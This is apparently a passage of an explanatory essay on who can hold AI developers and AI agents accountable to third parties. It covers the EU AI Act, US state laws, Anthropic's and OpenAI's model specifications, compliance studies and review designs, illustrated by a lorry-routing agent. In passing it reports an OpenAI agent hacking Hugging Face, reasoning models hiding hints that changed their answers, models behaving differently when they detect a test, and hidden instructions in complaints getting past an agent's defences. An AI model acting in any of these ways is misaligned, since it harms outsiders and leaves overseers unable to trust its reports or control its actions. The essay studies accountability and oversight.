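The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes companies that use AI systems from developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. Unlike the EU's data protection law, the Act does not give complainants a right to take the authority to court if it does nothing. Whether they can do so depends on their own country's law.

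Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a business or public body uses a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, to make a decision about them. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which might give them enough to bring a discrimination claim. However, they must ask the organisation that made the decision, not the developer, and they cannot use Article 86 to reverse it. The EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, so the right may be worth little before then. An AI system that sends lorries down a residential street probably isn't high-risk.

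The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread on a large scale. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, so the developer does not choose who examines the model. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in California.

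However, the right to lodge a complaint about a general-purpose model belongs to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on it. A start-up whose app depends on the hacking model has this right, but the hospital patient does not. She could still write to the Commission, or complain to her national authority, which might pass her complaint on.

### Following a procedure or striking a fair balance

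The three state laws mostly let their enforcers check whether a developer followed its own procedure. SB 53 requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the measures it takes when a model crosses them. California's attorney general could object if a framework left out one of these subjects, but he would have little ground to object if it set the threshold so high that the hacking model never reached it. The French vigilance law goes further because it requires suitable measures, so the judges in the La Poste case could ask whether the company's measures fitted the risks.

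SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to investigate every refused request within a day. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe their subjects "in detail", and its new office could demand more. An auditor in Illinois can recommend better procedures, but checks the developer against the developer's own framework.

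In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings, as something safety will partly depend on. The main argument for checking developers' procedures is that developers understand their models better than any official does. An agency that set the safeguards itself might require the wrong ones, and technical change would soon make them out of date. Published frameworks and incident reports could give regulators the knowledge to write better rules later. Until then, at least, the laws let the company that profits from the risk decide how much of it other people should bear.

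The FTC and the European Commission can go further. The FTC's unfairness test compares the injury to consumers with the benefits of a practice, and the Commission can decide that a developer has not reduced a systemic risk enough. Both would be judging the danger to large groups of people, and neither has to decide whether £300 of fuel justified waking a street or whether a particular patient's operation was given enough weight.

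| Law | Main duty | Who may complain | Who may sue or enforce | Sanction | What the enforcer can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents; make no false safety statements | Anyone, about a critical incident; safety staff, about dangers and violations | Attorney general; safety staff, over retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation | Whether the developer did what the Act and its framework require |
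| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | Anyone, about a critical incident | Attorney general; the new office, over registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Anyone, about a critical incident; safety staff, about dangers and violations | Attorney general; the state emergency agency, over registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, with an auditor's report to help |
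| California SB 813 | None for developers; approved auditors must report yearly to the state | No special right | State agency | An auditor can lose its approval | The auditor's competence and independence |
| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Auditors must register and stay independent | Anyone, about an auditor | State agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Removal from the register | The auditor's conduct |
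| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Meet safety rules; explain certain decisions | Anyone, to a national authority | National authorities | Fines and orders to correct or withdraw the system | Whether the system meets the rules and is safe |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Companies that build on the model | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | Whether the developer has reduced the risk enough |
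| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No unfair or deceptive practices | Anyone, informally | FTC | An order, then penalties for breaking it | Whether a claim misleads; whether a practice's benefits outweigh the injury |

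## Who can hold an AI system to the rules it follows when it weighs people's interests?

Suppose the delivery company hands its routing to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Every evening the agent reads the orders, the traffic and the fuel prices, then sends forty drivers down the residential street. No manager writes a paper about the noise, and no director discusses it. The new safety laws for AI developers do not cover this choice, because they deal with catastrophic harm. How much weight the agent gives the residents' interests depends on how the developer trained the model, what the company told the agent to do, and the developer's behaviour specification, the document that sets out how its system should act.

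### What the specifications ask of a model

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should follow, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (operators) and users. The delivery company is an operator, but the residents are not principals. Claude should still use "good judgment regarding the interests and wellbeing of any non-principals where relevant". When it negotiates for somebody, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

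When a principal's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The weight Claude gives a possible harm should depend on factors including its probability, severity and breadth, whether people consented, and whether Claude would be the direct cause. Several of these favour the residents, because the harm is almost certain and falls on two hundred people who never agreed to it. But the harm is mild, and Claude need only avoid actions whose risks "clearly" outweigh their benefits. If each resident values a year of undisturbed nights at £600, the lorries do about £329 of harm a night and save about £300. The harm exceeds the saving, but not clearly, so a model could follow Anthropic's constitution and still choose the street.

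The company's instructions make the street more likely. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, except where this means, among other things, "causing significant harm to third parties". Anthropic does not define "significant".

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec covers outsiders partly under harm minimisation, which concerns the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and partly under care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including "attending to the circumstances of those affected". The foundation, however, is faithfulness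 to intent, and the intentions that count are those of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* names the same three as sources of instructions.

Some of the new examples do protect outsiders. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants a birthday invitation for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. Another user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and give no guidance on difficult cases. These two fit his description, because few people would want the model to act differently. Neither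 involves a modest gain for the user and a modest loss for many strangers.

One change may weaken the residents' position. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), controlling side effects is now a "user-level" principle, which users can normally override. Mowshowitz found it at the top, or "root", level in the previous version, where only OpenAI can change a principle. The agent might therefore ignore noise if a haulier told it to, unless one of OpenAI's firmer safety rules applied.

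### Rules that their author can rewrite

Neither specification gives a user or an outsider a right to sue. A user's contract with the developer is the terms of service, and the residents have no contract with the developer. An agent that fails to consider the residents breaches a document that its developer wrote and may revise at any time, whereas directors who fail to consider them at least breach a statute.

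Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the constitution. Colleagues and several Claude models contributed, and Anthropic thanks 17 outside commentators, including academics, AI researchers and two Catholic clergymen. Anthropic expects to change the document in important ways and does not intend it as a "rigid legal document". The constitution covers only mainline models, so a resident could not be sure it applied to a specialised routing model. OpenAI revised its Spec on 18 August 2026 and again ten weeks later.

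Lawfare notes that Anthropic's document imitates a traditional constitution in that its values override any other instruction from the company or a user. A citizen can often ask a court whether a government has broken its constitution, but Anthropic writes the rules, trains the model on them and judges the result. Gadinis calls this pattern "corporate ordering". Mor, Abend and colleagues observe in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page document is written primarily for Claude.

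Anthropic asks Claude models what they think of the constitution, and hopes to develop more formal ways for them to disagree with it. It sets out no comparable process for outsiders.

When a model violates its specification, it is hard to treat the violation even as a broken promise, because both companies describe how they want their models to behave and admit that the models fall short. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI repeated this admission when it released the October version. A developer that lied about its safety rules could face penalties for false statements, but a statement about what it aims to do is seldom false. A specification is more useful as evidence in an injury claim, and Bowen Wan's parents have tried to use the Model Spec this way against OpenAI.

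Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, binds the businesses that use Claude. From 12 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop any equipment Claude controls that could injure somebody. When Claude makes recommendations about a person's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them, and the person must know that an AI was involved. If the delivery company broke these rules, Anthropic could close its account. A resident could report the company but could not make Anthropic act.

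### Do models follow their specifications?

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It split the specifications into more than a hundred statements, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each one, and had other models judge whether the answers complied. The study checked whether a developer's specification, its model's answers and its own model's verdicts agreed. This is a low bar, since each developer's system was judging its own model's answers, but the study still found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers.

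*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one legitimate value ahead of another. The models diverged sharply in over 70,000 of them. Where they disagreed most, they broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers blame contradictions between principles, vague wording and too little detail to tell a good answer from a merely acceptable one. Three models used to judge compliance agreed with one another only moderately, scoring about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

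That second result matters more for the residents because their complaint is about a trade-off between money and sleep, and the specifications often don't settle trade-offs. A reviewer would struggle to find a breach if expert readers of the same rule reached opposite conclusions.

No published study appears to measure how well models follow their rules about outsiders. Both of these studies mostly examined answers to a person who had asked for something, not what an agent does to strangers over months of work. Real incidents give only a rough idea of how well models do. CNA notes that OpenAI revised its Spec under scrutiny after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, an outsider. Hugging Face could detect a break-in, but a resident cannot see how an agent weighed her sleep.

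A test would be easy to design. Researchers could give a model the same routing task hundreds of times, change only the number of sleeping residents and the fuel saved, and record when it switches from the bypass to the street.

### Could the agent answer for its own breach?

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, as an honest employee would. This matters most in high-stakes settings such as government, where an official could otherwise use obedient agents to replace staff who are unwilling to break the law. Older proposals for building law into computers assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, but current models can read statutes. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could give agents duties without giving them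 rights, much as it created duties for companies.

This protects the residents only as far as the law does. If a night-time lorry ban covered the street, a law-following agent would respect it even when its dispatcher asked for the cheapest route. If the only rule were a duty to consider the residents, the agent could consider them and still choose the street.

Other proposals would make AI systems legal persons, able to own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, though by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), favour letting advanced systems make contracts, hold property and sue. Their main argument is that this would make people safer, because a system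 with something to lose has more reason to cooperate with them.

The obvious objection to suing an AI system is that it has no money. Suppose the law made the routing agent a person, required the company to give it £20,000, and no longer held the company responsible. The lorries cost the residents £120,000 a year, but they could recover only £20,000, while the company would keep £90,000 of its annual saving. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. Supporters of making AI systems legal persons can reply that the law could require insurance and leave the owner liable as well. Maritime law already lets claimants seize a ship to satisfy a debt. But once the owner is fully liable and insured, suing the agent adds little.

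The other objection is that sanctions restrain people who expect them, but a fine changes nothing in a model unless somebody retrains it, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a court rules. Thousands of copies may also be running at once, which makes it unclear whom the court has punished. O'Keefe's side can answer that companies do not feel punishment either, and that a court could order somebody to restrict, retrain or shut down an agent. Anthropic wants Claude to accept this kind of correction from the people properly in charge of it. That makes a court order easier to carry out, but a system trained to accept being switched off has little reason to fear it, so the threat can influence only the people who own and run the system.

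In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Moffatt was a customer, so the case did not test what a company owes an outsider, but blaming the software would be no more persuasive against a resident.

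The delivery company is the best party to hold responsible for the lorries, because it gains from the route, holds the records and can change the route tonight. A dispatcher who typed "cheapest route" has less control and less money. The developer cannot see the street, but it can change how its model weighs neighbours' interests for every haulier that uses it. If the model gave too little weight to residents' sleep in a hundred towns, the developer would be the better target, because correcting the problem through separate complaints against hauliers would be slow.

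### What a resident would need

To challenge the agent's choice, a resident needs the same things she needed against the directors, and the first is information. She would have to know that an AI system picked the route, and no general law requires a haulier to tell her. A sign on the lorries with a web address would be enough. She also needs a log of the reasons for the choice. The agent could easily record the routes it compared, the fuel cost of each, how many residents it assumed lived along them and what the company had told it to do.

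The agent's own explanation is less reliable than that record. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect what drives its behaviour, but its researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. One of Anthropic's models disclosed them only about a quarter of the time. The agent might write "I considered the residents" without having given them any weight, just as a board's minutes might record consideration that never took place.

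A reviewer can rerun an AI agent's decision with the residents removed from the inputs, which nobody can do with a board's decision. If the agent picks the street at the same price whether two hundred people live there or none, it did not weigh their interests. This test requires the company to keep the inputs and the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

The resident would then need a right to complain and a body to hear her complaint. If complaints go only to the haulier, the company is again judging itself. If they go to a second AI system from the same developer, that system may undervalue sleep in the same way. A human reviewer whom neither the haulier nor the developer can dismiss would be more credible.

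The reviewer also needs a standard, and the stress tests showed why "good judgment" and "care" are too loose. A published rule could be firmer. It might allow no more than five lorries an hour after 11 p.m. unless the alternative costs more than £2 for each person woken. Anyone could then check that the agent broke the rule on the street, where the saving is about £1.50 a person.

The company can easily fix the problem by changing one instruction to move the lorries. To be compensated for the sleep they have already lost, the residents would need a contract, a statute or a successful nuisance claim.

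### Review on complaint

The most familiar design is a body that reviews a decision when somebody complains. It suits unusual cases, such as when a resident is recovering from surgery and the agent could not have known.

The weakness of such a review is its cost. If a reviewer spends three hours on a complaint at £50 an hour, the review costs £150. Moving the lorries for one night brings a total net benefit of about £28, so a review that changes only one night's route isn't worth holding. If the ruling changes the route for a year, the benefit is about £10,000. A reviewing body therefore needs the power to change the rule the agent follows, not just its route on one night.

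Complaints are also easy to fake. A rival haulier could use a chatbot to write five hundred letters from invented residents who say they can't sleep, and people beside the bypass have a real interest in keeping the lorries where they are. If the agent reads the complaints itself, somebody could hide instructions in one. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in an email as information, not commands, but attackers sometimes get past such defences. A reviewer could verify addresses and rely on measured noise instead of the number of letters. Checking complaints creates a privacy problem, because a resident may have to reveal her illness or her work shifts to show how much she has lost, and the log may contain customers' addresses and drivers' movements. The reviewer could read the full file in confidence and publish only a summary.

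### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known complaint body for decisions that software often makes. It reviews what the company removes from or leaves on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and took its first cases in October 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust, to which it gave $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. The Board's members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, judge decisions against Meta's own policies and values and against human rights standards. Meta has to carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law.

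Users sent Meta's Oversight Board nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it published 12 decisions. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued more than fifty decisions, most of which overturned Meta's decisions. The Board picks cases that raise wider issues, so the high reversal rate does not mean that Meta is usually wrong. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but need not follow them. At the end of 2025, the Board reported that it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of them.

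The Board shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders overrule it in public, and that one ruling can lead to a change for millions of people. But an appellant can expect little individual review. A person normally needs an account to appeal, so someone who is defamed in a post but does not use Meta's services is in much the same position as the street's residents. The Board also cannot stop Meta from rewriting the rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its policy on hateful conduct, and the Board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

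### Auditing many decisions

An auditor could examine thousands of decisions for a pattern that no complainant can see. Suppose she reruns the agent's choice for the street at different fuel savings and finds that it stops using the bypass once the saving passes £100. With two hundred residents, that values a disturbed night at 50p a person. The residents' own figure of £600 a year is about £1.64 a night, so the agent gives their interests less than a third of the weight they would. If it stops using the bypass only above £500 in a richer district of the same size, it values a night there at £2.50 a person, and the company also has a discrimination problem.

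Auditors could find the same pattern in real routes, but they would need a lot of them. If the agent uses residential streets 60% of the time in poor districts and 50% in rich ones, auditors would need nearly 400 decisions from each type of district to be reasonably sure that the difference was not chance. A resident who recorded one decision a day would have only about thirty after a month.

An audit doesn't rely on complaints, so nobody can flood it with false ones, and it can use counts of residents instead of medical details. But somebody still has to decide how much a night's sleep should count. A model may also behave differently if it detects the test, and an average can hide that the lorries hurt the recovering patient far more than they hurt her neighbours. The auditor's independence matters as much here as in Illinois, where the developer will pick and pay the auditor.

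### Representatives who can challenge the rule

Under a third design, representatives of the people affected could challenge the agent's instructions before it applies them. A residents' association could object that 50p was too low and take the dispute to an independent panel. French companies already have to draw up their warning systems with the unions, and a court has held La Poste to this requirement. Winston's Public Benefit Plan would give a company's intended beneficiaries a similar role.

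AI developers have tried milder versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people around the world and changed some of its Model Spec in response. In both cases the company decided what to do with the answers, and participants could not appeal the decision.

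Representatives cost less than thousands of reviews, and a good rule protects people who never complain. But representatives may not speak for everyone. The street's association would be willing to send the lorries past the people who live beside the bypass, so both groups would need representatives. A rival haulier could pay for an association, so it is important to publish who funds each one. And a model that serves millions of businesses affects too many groups for its developer to include them all. Representatives would be more practical for one haulier's routing rules than for a whole behaviour specification.

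| | Review on complaint | Audit of many decisions | Representatives challenge the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | An unusual loss to one person | A low weight given to a whole group | A bad rule before anyone applies it |
| Main cost | Staff time for every case | Test runs, records and expert auditors | Meetings, advice and a panel for disputes |
| Privacy | Complainants may reveal health or work details | Counts of people are often enough | Little personal data |
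| Manipulation | False complaints and hidden instructions | A model or company that behaves better under test | Groups that a rival secretly funds |
| Likely to miss | People who never complain | The person hurt far more than average | Groups without a seat |
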